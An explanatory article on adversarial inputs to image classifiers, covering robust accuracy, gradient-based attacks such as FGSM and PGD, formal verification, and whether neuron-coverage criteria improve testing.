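# Adversarial inputs in neural network verification and their occurrence in deployment

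## Adversarial inputs, verification and what tests miss

An adversarial input is made by taking an input that a machine-learning classifier labels correctly and making a small, deliberately chosen change, so that the classifier labels it wrongly although the right answer has not changed. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, called such inputs "adversarial examples", and most of the literature still uses that name. They made one for every image they tried, on every network they studied, including networks with very good test results. The subject is still open after more than a decade of work on attacks and defences, as the title of a recent theoretical paper, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), indicates.

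Adversarial inputs are a problem for anyone who has to verify a classifier, that is, to establish that it behaves as its task requires before others rely on it. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) name vehicle control, avionics and medical diagnosis as settings where errors are intolerable and ordinary testing is insufficient, because each test checks only one of the admissible inputs.

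### What a classifier computes

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. A computer represents a photograph as a list of numbers, usually between 0 and 1, that record the brightness of each pixel. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and then applies a simple nonlinear function, most often one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer produces a score for each class, and the label is the class with the highest score.

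Every possible image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the image. The classifier divides this space into regions with different labels, and its decision boundary is the surface between them, where the two highest scores tie. The true boundary is where the correct label changes. The two boundaries never coincide exactly, and an adversarial input lies between them because the change made to the original image moved it across the classifier's boundary but not the true one.

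### What accuracy on a test set shows

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled inputs that they kept out of training. Accuracy is the share of these inputs that the classifier labels correctly. If the test set is a fair sample of the inputs the classifier will receive in use, accuracy is a good estimate of how often it will label them correctly.

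But a test set of ten thousand images is ten thousand points in a very large space. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, measured how far apart such points lie in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Even in the closest pair of test images, some pixel differs by 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, much more than the changes verifiers normally consider. No test image is therefore in the immediate neighbourhood of another, so test accuracy doesn't directly measure how a network behaves in those neighbourhoods.

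Tests can also miss adversarial inputs that lie outside the data, as an example from *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) shows. In a two-dimensional version of the example, all the data lie on a horizontal line, with one class to the left of zero and the other to the right, so the true boundary is the vertical axis. Suppose a classifier's boundary is instead a line through zero, tilted very slightly from the horizontal. The classifier labels every data point correctly, but each point sits just above or below its boundary, so a tiny vertical step changes the predicted class without bringing the point any closer to the true boundary. The classifier therefore scores 100% on any number of test points drawn from the line, even though every one of them has an adversarial input beside it.

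Real images behave similarly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Deliberately changing each pixel by 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They compared classifiers of this sort to a "Potemkin village", or façade, because the classifiers work well on naturally occurring data but fail on inputs that rarely occur naturally.

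### How small is small

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that a test or proof allows. A value of ε means little without the distance that goes with it, and two distances are common:

- The largest single change, or L∞ distance, is the greatest difference at any one pixel: max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|.
- The Euclidean length, or L2 distance, combines all the differences: √Σ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

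Szegedy and colleagues measured the size of a perturbation by its Euclidean length, whereas most verification work uses the largest change to any single input value. Goodfellow and colleagues justified the second measure by pointing out that an ordinary digital image stores each pixel in 8 bits and so discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier should therefore not respond to a change smaller than this at every pixel.

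Small changes to many pixels can add up to change a classifier's label. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each of 784 pixels by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, adds the results, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total. If the total for some image is 1, moving every pixel by 0.013 in the unfavourable direction lowers it by 784 × 0.1 × 0.013, or about 1.02, and the label flips. The largest change to any single pixel is 0.013, but the Euclidean length of the whole change is 28 times as great, about 0.36. Anyone comparing two robustness claims therefore has to check which distance each one uses.

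The best-known adversarial input is a picture of a panda that Goodfellow and colleagues altered with ε = 0.007. A radiology overview, *Convolutional neural networks*, reprints the example and reports that the network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3%, though a human viewer sees no difference. The alteration was made to the high-precision numbers inside the computer, and Goodfellow notes in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that it is too small to change the 8-bit version of the picture. Saving the altered picture as an ordinary image file would therefore have erased the alteration, and the network would have labelled it "panda" again. The adversarial input exists, but it could not have reached the network through a normal photograph.

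Goodfellow (2018) observed that the field has no standard definition of adversarial inputs, and he preferred one that requires an attacker who intends to cause a mistake. The narrower definition at the start of this section also requires a small change and an original input that the network classifies correctly. It excludes unaltered photographs that the network misclassifies and failures under random noise, where nobody chose the change.

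### Local robustness and robust accuracy

A classifier is locally robust at an input x if every input within ε of x gets the same label as x. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) points out that sensor noise and uncleaned data disturb inputs, so the property is useful even where nobody expects an attack.

Local robustness does not imply correctness, because it also holds when the classifier gives x and everything around it the same wrong label. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) avoids this by requiring the true label throughout the neighbourhood. Robust accuracy also requires correct labels, since it is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have no flipping input within ε. If a classifier gets 95 of 100 test images right, and 60 of those 95 have a flipping input within ε, its accuracy is 95% and its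 robust accuracy is 35%.

Most published robustness figures give the share of images for which a search found no adversarial input. Such a figure is an upper limit on the true share, because a better search may find adversarial inputs that the first one missed.

### Testing, falsification and proof

Someone who reports that a classifier has "passed verification" may mean any of three activities, and they support very different claims.

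Testing means running the classifier on chosen inputs and checking the labels. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) explain that testing gives only a lower bound on the number of inputs that cause failure. If tests find n such inputs, the engineer knows that at least n exist, but a security guarantee requires knowing that at most n exist. Goodfellow and Papernot cite the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs."

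Falsification is a search for an input that breaks a required property, usually by an algorithm that moves step by step towards worse behaviour. Finding such an input disproves the property, but failing to find one does not prove it, because the search may have been too weak or have started in the wrong place. Even a successful search can mislead about the extent of the problem. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) warns that falsification methods tend to settle on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe, and leave the other possible failures unexplored.

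Formal verification computes a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated region. Vorobyov and Ilyushin write this as showing that ψ(f(x)) holds for all x in a set X, where f is the network and ψ is the required property. Software usually checks whether f(x) violates ψ for any x in X. It proves the property if it shows that no such x exists, returns a counterexample if it finds one, or, as Kwiatkowska and Zhang note, ends without a conclusion.

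A proof of local robustness is much stronger than a test at the same point, but it covers only one neighbourhood. Goodfellow and Papernot raised two objections that still apply. First, nobody can foresee every future input, so nobody can list all the inputs around which the label should stay constant. Second, the neighbourhoods are somewhat arbitrary. Researchers keep the radius ε small so that everyone agrees on the right label inside, but the region that should have a single label is presumably larger and less regular. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen likewise say that proofs around test inputs give no guarantee around unseen ones. A claim such as "we proved 80% of the test set robust" therefore applies only to the neighbourhoods of those test inputs.

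### Three kinds of coverage gap

A coverage gap is something relevant that no test has exercised. It can lie in three places.

A test set may miss some of a network's internal behaviour by leaving some units, or some combinations of units, inactive throughout. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes testing methods that generate inputs to increase measures of internal coverage. The intuition is that a network is less likely to have an undetected defect if tests have exercised more of its behaviour, but whether this is true is an empirical question.

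Another is the input space, where whole regions contain no test point, including the immediate surroundings of the test points themselves.

The last is the intended conditions of use, such as night, fog, a worn sign or a different make of camera. Autonomous vehicle engineers call the full set of these conditions the operational design domain, and RoboticLab's *Introduction to Validation and Verification in Autonomy* stresses how wide it can be. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, add that safety requirements generally concern a system together with its surroundings. For example, "The car shall not hit pedestrians" concerns both the car and the pedestrians, so examining the classifier alone cannot show whether the requirement is met.

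Closing one gap in a test set may not close another. A large set of sunny street scenes might activate every unit in a network but contain no fog. An adversarial input made from one of those scenes tests a part of the input space that the set missed, and perhaps some new internal behaviour, but it still shows a sunny street and so does not test how the network handles fog.

Can adversarial inputs fill these gaps by revealing faults that other tests miss? And do the errors they reveal occur often enough in deployment to matter?

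### Four meanings of "how often"

The second question has no single answer, because people who ask how often adversarial errors occur may have any of four fractions in mind.

| What one counts | Out of what | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs with a flipping input within ε | All test inputs | Robust accuracy, which falls as the count rises |
| Random inputs that the classifier gets wrong | Inputs drawn from a stated distribution | Probabilistic robustness, for random changes around an input; failure rate, for the inputs expected in use |
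| Inputs that someone has altered to cause an error | All inputs reaching the deployed system | Attack rate |
| Operations that end in harm | All operations, such as journeys or scans | Rate of harmful system-level failures |

The first two can differ greatly for the same network. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the label stays the same when the change comes from a stated random distribution. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes it as robustness to most changes instead of all. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both properties on an ordinarily trained network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. Its accuracy was 94.85%, but its robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of search methods, was 0.0%. When they applied uniformly random changes of size up to 0.03 to the images it had classified correctly, the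 label stayed right 97.64% of the time. At a size of 0.12, that figure dropped to 47.07%, so a probabilistic claim is incomplete unless it states the distribution.

The denominators in that comparison differ too. Robust accuracy is a share of all test images, while the random-change figure covers only images that the network labelled correctly before the change. The denominator is easy to get wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that an earlier study's code seems to have included initially misclassified images in its robustness score, and they corrected for it.

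Two apparently conflicting claims about how rare adversarial inputs are can both be true, because they concern different sets of points. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial inputs as low-probability "pockets" that are hard to hit by randomly sampling points close to a real image, and conceded that they did not know how often such inputs appear. Goodfellow later called the idea of small pockets a myth, but he was considering random points anywhere in the input space. He pointed out that most of these are misclassified and that one network labelled about 70% of pure noise images as horses.

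The attack rate depends on whether anyone has a motive to attack. Goodfellow's example is a spammer trying to get past a filter, who has reason to send altered inputs every day, while a classifier that sorts a hobbyist's holiday photographs has no such opponent. The harm from a wrong label depends on the rest of the system. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard image in which changing one pixel switches the network's classification of a traffic light from red to green, and they call this potentially unsafe if there is no fallback safety measure. With a fallback, the same error might have no consequence.

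Nobody can calculate one of these fractions from another without further facts about the noise, the attackers or the safeguards. Much of the disagreement over adversarial inputs is about which fraction should guide the work. Goodfellow and Papernot hold that security requires guarantees for unusual inputs that an attacker might craft, since an attacker can send inputs that the testers never tried. On this view, a flipping input is a defect even if it would rarely occur by chance. Zhang and colleagues consider the probability of failure under random change arguably more relevant to real applications, many of which only need to keep the risk below an acceptable threshold. If so, a flipping input that never occurs by chance or comes from an attacker would be a poor reason to reject a classifier.

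## Searching for a small change that flips the output

Falsification by random changes is slow, so most searches reuse a calculation from training. Developers use it to adjust a network's weights, but it can also show how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. A search can then change every pixel at once in the damaging direction.

### The steps of a search

A typical search goes as follows:

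1. Choose the seed inputs, which are the images to start from. Set aside any that the classifier already gets wrong.
2. Choose a distance and a perturbation budget ε.
3. Choose a loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the right label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right label.
4. Calculate the gradient, which is the list of rates at which the loss changes with each pixel, and move the image a step in the direction that raises the loss.
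5. If the image is now more than ε from the seed, project it back, which means replacing it with the nearest image that the budget allows.
6. Repeat for a set number of steps, then restart from another random point near the seed.
7. If the label flips, check that the right answer is still the same.

Researchers don't inspect thousands of altered images by eye, so in practice the last check depends on choosing a small enough ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that ε could be as large as 0.25 for handwritten digits because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper, and people can easily read the altered digits. For small colour photographs, the usual ε is 8/255, or about 0.03.

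Some searches optimize for other goals besides a high loss, such as activating untested parts of the network or keeping the altered image natural.

### The sign method

The simplest search takes a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues called it the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the seed, y its right label, θ the network's weights and J the loss. ∇ₓJ is the gradient, and the sign function keeps only the sign of each entry. Every pixel therefore moves up or down by the full ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.25, this one step made a small neural network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

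A larger version of the earlier linear classifier shows why the method works. Suppose that it has 3,072 inputs, the number in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, and a score of 2 for some image. Every weight is again 0.1 or −0.1, and the sign of the score decides the label. The most damaging change lowers each input that has a positive weight and raises each input that has a negative one. If every input moves by 0.01, the score falls by

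0.01 × 0.1 × 3,072 = 3.07

The new score is −1.07, so the label flips. All 3,072 changes push the score in the same direction, whereas random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. In general, the score moves by ε × m × n, where ε is the size of the change to each input, m is the average size of a weight, and n is the number of inputs. A smaller change to each input can therefore flip a classifier that has more inputs.

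For a linear classifier, the sign method lowers the score as much as any change within ε can, because the gradient is the same everywhere. The label in the example can flip only if ε is at least 2 ÷ 307.2, or about 0.0065. If the method fails to flip the label at ε = 0.006, that proves no adversarial input exists within that distance. A failed search does not prove this for a neural network, because the gradient changes with the image, and the best direction at the seed may be a poor one a short distance away.

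### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient at each. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, gives the update rule as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xᵗ), y)))

where xᵗ is the image after t steps, f the network, L the loss and α the step size. Π is the projection back into the allowed region. When the budget limits the largest change to any pixel, projection just means trimming each pixel separately. If a pixel starts at 0.40 and ε is 0.10, it may go no higher than 0.50. A step that takes it to 0.515 ends at 0.50, and a second trim keeps every pixel between 0 and 1.

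Durgule's settings are typical. Each search started at a random point within ε of the seed and took 20 steps of ε/4. To measure robust accuracy, he ran three searches per image and counted the image as broken if any succeeded.

PGD searches for the highest loss within a fixed budget, while other attacks search for the smallest change that flips the label. The best known of these, the Carlini–Wagner attack, minimises d(x, x′) + c · g(x′), where d is the distance from the seed, g is a penalty that falls to zero once the wrong label has the highest score, and the constant c sets the balance between distance and penalty.

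### When only the outputs are visible

Someone who can send inputs to a classifier but cannot see inside it cannot calculate the gradient directly. If the classifier returns its scores, a search can try random changes and keep those that lower the correct label's score relative to the others. Square Attack is a widely used example. If the classifier returns only its label, a search can start from an image that is already misclassified and move it towards the seed for as long as the label stays wrong.

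A third option is to make adversarial inputs on a similar network and reuse them. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a network that had gone through adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial inputs during training and teach the network to label them correctly. Inputs made on an ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained network 19.6% of the time, compared with 17.9% for inputs that the sign method made directly on the adversarially trained network. The direct search therefore missed adversarial inputs for at least 1.7% of the test images, even though it had full access to the network.

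### What a hit and a miss establish

If even a crude search finds a small change that flips the classifier's output, the classifier is not locally robust at the original input. Anyone can confirm the result by running the altered image through the classifier again. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove robustness, because it may have missed such a change. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) measured how often and by how much a good search, the Carlini–Wagner attack, misses the smallest change that flips the output. For comparison, the paper found that smallest change to within 0.001 by running Reluplex, a formal verifier, at one distance after another.

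The method worked only on very small networks. The networks Carlini and colleagues tested had fewer than 100 hidden units and classified handwritten digits with 97% accuracy. They tried to turn each of ten images into each of the nine other digits, for a total of 90 runs. On the ordinary network, the verifier finished 38 of these runs when distance was measured by the largest change to any pixel. In those 38 runs, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. Across their experiments, they concluded that the attack often came within 6.6% to 13% of the true minimum.

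That was a good average result for the attack, but in many individual cases the nearest adversarial input was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack had found. The attack had followed the gradient to a local minimum, a point that no small step improves even though a better point exists elsewhere. The attack found the nearest adversarial input when the researchers first nudged the image towards it, but random nudges did not help much.

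Errors of this size matter when the budget ε falls between the distance to the nearest adversarial input and the distance to the one the search finds. If those distances are 0.038 and 0.042, and ε is 0.04, the search will find no adversarial input within the budget, and the image will count as robust when it is not.

### How far weak searches overstate robust accuracy

Exact minimum distances are still infeasible to compute for most large networks, so recent evaluations compare weaker searches with stronger ones. The usual reference is AutoAttack, which combines four searches with fixed settings: two variants of PGD, a search for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack (*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, 2026). An image counts as robust only if all four searches fail.

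*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested 29 of the most robust image classifiers then available, all adversarially trained. For every classifier, PGD with 100 steps and the cross-entropy loss gave a robust accuracy 2.0 to 9.2 percentage points higher than AutoAttack did. The gap was largest for an ImageNet model that blends a robust classifier with an ordinary one. Its robust accuracy was 67.55% under PGD and 58.31% under AutoAttack.

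They then combined 17 searches against the ten CIFAR-10 models in the group. This lowered AutoAttack's figure by 0.99 points for one model and by less than 0.2 for the other nine. These small differences suggest that AutoAttack's figures for these models are nearly right, but all 17 searches follow gradients, so they could be missing the same inputs.

A weak search can overestimate robustness by far more for networks without adversarial training. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, tested 42 pretrained vision networks, each with a simple classifier attached, and counted how many correctly labelled images kept their label under PGD. For the widely used ViT-B/16, 60.1% did after ten steps, but only 8.4% did after 200. Going from ten to 200 steps lowered this share by at least 20 percentage points for 17 of the 42 networks,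 but by only 2.0 points for DINO ViT-S/16.

The ten-step survival rate had almost no rank correlation with the later loss (−0.006), so it did not help predict which networks would collapse. Drift, a quantity Huang and colleagues took from the same short search, had a rank correlation of 0.811. To calculate drift, they measured how much further ten steps of PGD reduced the correct label's lead over its closest rival than a single step did, then divided this by the reduction that the gradient at the seed predicts. If a laboratory could run the long search on only 11 of the 42 networks, choosing those with the most drift would catch 11 of the 17 fragile ones. Choosing by survival rate would catch five, about as many as choosing at random.

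The worst overstatements of robustness come from defences that disrupt the gradient without removing the adversarial inputs, which is called gradient masking. PGD then has no useful gradient to follow and fails to find those inputs. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that AutoAttack's developers re-tested more than 50 defended models in 2020 and obtained a lower robust accuracy for all but one, often by more than 10 points. Searches that do not follow the gradient can help detect gradient masking. An early one, from *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019), matched PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack on some networks and significantly outperformed them on others.

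Even two strong searches can each miss images that the other breaks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduces a search for attacks that may alter only a few pixels. Across the paper's CIFAR-10 tests, this search broke 455 images that a leading rival missed, and the rival broke 263 that the new search missed. An evaluator who ran only one of them would have counted hundreds of breakable images as robust.

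### Present figures on standard benchmarks

RobustBench, the main public record of robust accuracy, is a leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to every entry. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared its 186 adversarially trained models with the best classifiers without such training. The table shows the leading entry on each of RobustBench's four lists.

| Images | Distance and ε | Best robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered images | Best ordinary classifier, unaltered images |
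|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Largest change, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Largest change, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Largest change, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

On the first list, AutoAttack flips the best model's output on almost one in five of the images that the model had labeled correctly. Making the models robust also increases their errors on unaltered images. Each robust accuracy is an upper limit for that model. The newest entry dates from 2024, so there may be more robust models that nobody has submitted.

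### Choices that change the result

Robust accuracy falls as ε, the limit on the size of the change, rises, so a single figure describes only one point on a curve. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) plots the whole curve, which also makes some faulty searches easy to spot. With no limit, a search should be able to flip the output for any image, because it could replace one picture with another. One library's version of an attack did so for only 42.9% of CIFAR-10 images, which pointed to a problem with the search rather than to robust classifiers.

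Results from a few seed images may not hold for others. In the experiment by Carlini and colleagues, adversarial training moved the nearest adversarial input about four times further away on average, but moved it closer in 7 of the 35 cases they could compare. The source of the images also matters. When Xie and colleagues replaced the ImageNet test images with a million pictures from the web, the share of images whose predicted label the search failed to change fell from above 59% to below 19% for five leading models. The web pictures came without correct labels, so some of those predictions were probably wrong before the search began, and the lower figure is not strictly a robust accuracy.

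Cross-entropy loss guides the search poorly when a network is very confident, because its gradient shrinks towards zero as the probability of the right label approaches 1, and rounding errors can then distort the gradient's direction. Losses that compare the scores of the leading classes avoid much of this problem. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, scoring each by how close it came to the smallest flipping changes that any of them found. On ImageNet, one library's implementation of an improved PGD attack scored 97%, while the original implementation, which used a different loss by default, scored 39.1%.

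**Steps and restarts.** Adding steps is worthwhile as long as robust accuracy keeps falling. On models that already resist attack, it may level off early. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cut AutoAttack from 100 steps to 40 and left out one of its four searches, and its robust accuracy figures were only about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's. Restarts can't raise measured robust accuracy if each one adds a full search, but if they share a fixed number of steps, each search is shorter and may stop too soon. Xie and colleagues found that splitting 100 steps among five starts raised one model's measured robust accuracy from 71.10% to 71.48%.

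Researchers usually search a copy of the network that accepts pixel values of any precision, but the deployed program may read 8-bit images, resize them and use coarser arithmetic. With exact pixel values, a budget of 0.007 is enough to flip the label of the linear classifier above. Pixels in an 8-bit image can change only in steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039, so the same budget allows just one step per pixel. That lowers the score by 1.20, which is too little to flip the label. Two steps would lower it by 2.41 and flip the label, but they exceed the budget. As with the altered panda, the research copy therefore has an adversarial input that no 8-bit image can reproduce.

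Coarser arithmetic in the deployed program shifts the network's scores slightly, which can also create adversarial inputs that the research copy lacks. An engineer should therefore test every adversarial input found in the research copy on the deployed program, and repeat the search there before giving any weight to a failure to find one.

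## Measuring test coverage and whether adversarial inputs improve it

Adversarial inputs partly fill one gap in test coverage, the input space immediately around known images. They can also activate parts of a network that other tests do not, but there is little evidence that increasing this kind of coverage makes a test set better at finding faults. They add almost no coverage of untested conditions of use, such as fog.

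Engineers who test ordinary software often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. A line that no test has run may contain an undetected bug. But code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because the program runs mostly the same lines for every image. What the network has learned is stored in its weights, so researchers have looked for something else to measure.

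### Neuron coverage

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed counting neurons, the units that each compute one weighted sum. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input:

neuron coverage = neurons with an output above t for at least one test input ÷ all neurons

Suppose a network has four neurons and the activation threshold t is 0.5. One image produces the outputs 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0, and another produces 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0. Together they activate the first three neurons, so coverage is 75%. A third image that activated only those three would not increase coverage, even if the network mislabelled it.

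Pei and colleagues compared this measure with code coverage by running ten randomly chosen test inputs through each of 15 networks, which classified images, steered cars or detected malware. The ten inputs ran 100% of the code for every network but never activated more than 34% of the neurons. In the three networks that classified ImageNet photographs, they activated 1.5% or less. The researchers counted a neuron as activated if its output was above 0.75 after rescaling the outputs in each layer to run from 0 to 1.

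This comparison shows that code coverage is a poor measure for neural networks, but it doesn't show that neuron coverage is a good one. A smaller experiment in the same paper provides better evidence for neuron coverage. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, compared with 45.9 for two images of different digits. Which neurons are active therefore depends on what the image shows, so a test set that activates more of them probably has more varied content.

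### How DeepXplore generates tests

DeepXplore is also a tool that generates new tests. It needs at least two networks trained for the same task, and it uses disagreement between them in place of human labels. If two networks classify the same image differently, at least one must be wrong. The procedure is:

1. Take a seed image that every network assigns to the same class, c.
2. Choose one network, j, at random, and a neuron, n, that no test has activated yet.
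3. Change the image by gradient search, as an attack would, but to increase the joint objective below.
4. Restrict each change to something that could happen to a camera, such as a change in brightness or a black rectangle over part of the picture.
5. When network j disagrees with the others, save the image and update the record of activated neurons.

The joint objective is

Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

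where Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and fₙ(x) is the output of neuron n. The first term keeps the other networks confident in the original class, the second pushes network j away from it, and the third activates the unused neuron. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these aims.

Starting from 2,000 seeds for each network, the tool found between 789 and 2,000 inputs that caused disagreement. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left at a bend but turned right, into the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker.

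To measure the effect of the coverage term, Pei and colleagues ran the tool on handwritten digits three times with the term and three times without it. The term raised neuron coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. But the generated images lay 7% to 30% further from their seeds, which Pei and colleagues took as a sign of greater diversity. They considered the added diversity worth finding fewer disagreements, because it is easy to produce many errors with the same cause by making tiny changes to one image. Distance from the seed is a rough measure of diversity, since a set of images can all lie far from their seeds in much the same way.

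With equal numbers of tests, DeepXplore's inputs activated 34.4% more neurons on average than randomly chosen test images and 33.2% more than adversarial inputs. The adversarial inputs therefore covered hardly any more of the networks than ordinary images did.

### Finer criteria

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the activation threshold. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) set it to 0 and found that two corner-case inputs covered all 52 neurons of LeNet-1, a digit classifier. Most images activate nearly all of this network's neurons at that threshold. With the threshold at 0.75, Pei and colleagues had covered only 32.7% of the neurons in the same type of network with ten images. Sekhon and Fleming also kept finding errors after reaching 100% coverage, so full coverage was no reason to stop testing.

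Several later criteria ask more of a test set. Three of them come from DeepGauge, a 2018 project, and Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, define them formally:

- **Multisection coverage** divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data into equal sections. A neuron counts as covered when the tests have reached all of its sections.
- **Boundary coverage** counts the neurons that some test pushes beyond the range seen in training.
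- **Top-neuron coverage** counts the neurons that rank among the most active in their layer for at least one test.

Sun and colleagues added four criteria adapted from modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which avionics engineers use for their most critical software. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose an alarm should sound if an aircraft is airborne and either too low or too fast. To show that height matters, an engineer needs two tests with the aircraft airborne at a safe speed, one at a safe height and one too low. The alarm should sound only in the second test.

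Sun and colleagues treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions. Their strictest analogue of MC/DC, sign-sign coverage, requires two inputs such that changing from one to the other switches exactly one neuron in a layer on or off and also switches a chosen neuron in the next layer. The other three criteria replace one or both of these switches with a change in value. Pairs of neurons far outnumber single neurons. For example, one test network had 152 neurons in its three hidden layers but 2,860 pairs of neurons in neighbouring hidden layers.

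For ten digit classifiers, Sun and colleagues generated tests that covered 86.7% to 100% of the pairs that sign-sign coverage requires. Between 5.8% and 18.9% of the generated test pairs were adversarial, meaning two very similar images received different labels. They took this as evidence that the criterion helps find faults. But their method also minimised the difference between the two images, so it would have tended to find adversarial inputs anyway.

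*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* makes this objection in general terms. According to this short 2019 paper, adversarial inputs occur throughout the finely divided space that such criteria define, while natural images are very sparse in it. The faults that earlier work credited to high coverage were therefore more likely found through the search for adversarial inputs.

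Engineers can now calculate all these measures easily. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides a tool that reports neuron coverage, the DeepGauge criteria and the MC/DC variants together. It is harder to judge how useful a high score is.

### Whether higher coverage means better tests

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tried to separate the effect of coverage from that of the search. They added a term to PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack that rewards activity spread evenly across a layer's neurons, and varied its weight to produce test sets with different levels of coverage. They generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks, then correlated neuron coverage with three qualities that a good test set might have.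 This gave 64 correlations for each quality across different networks, attacks and thresholds.

| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlations with coverage (0.7 or more) | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that the network gets wrong | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of predicted classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

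The result in the last row occurs because unaltered images of some classes activate more neurons than others, so the easiest way to raise coverage is to push every image towards one of those classes. In one set of altered digits, coverage was about 40% higher than for the originals, but the network labelled 45% of the images as 8s.

These results are a good reason not to generate tests by maximising neuron coverage. They are weaker evidence against using coverage to grade tests from other sources. The added term conflicted with the attack's goal, and average attack success fell from 65% without it to 35% at its greatest weight. Some of the negative correlations in the first row may reflect this conflict. Harel-Canada and colleagues do not call neuron coverage useless, and they point out that code coverage may not correlate with fault detection in ordinary software either.

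Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared networks instead of test sets. They trained 25 networks on digits or small photographs, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it on the resulting adversarial inputs, giving 100 networks in total. Neuron coverage on the standard test set correlated weakly and negatively (−0.16 to −0.29) with an estimate of how far away the nearest adversarial input must be. Most other coverage measures had no significant correlation with robustness.

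A coverage measure should show how thorough a test set is, and even a fragile network can have a thorough test set, so this comparison doesn't quite address what a tester needs to know. The same study has a more relevant result. Adding adversarial inputs to the tests raised coverage more for some networks than for others, but the networks with larger rises did not gain more robustness from retraining on those inputs.

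Later work has mostly supported this conclusion. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared coverage-guided test generation with gradient attacks. The coverage-guided method was less effective, according to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). A survey, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), reports that coverage has a weak correlation with robustness and no strong positive correlation with fairness.

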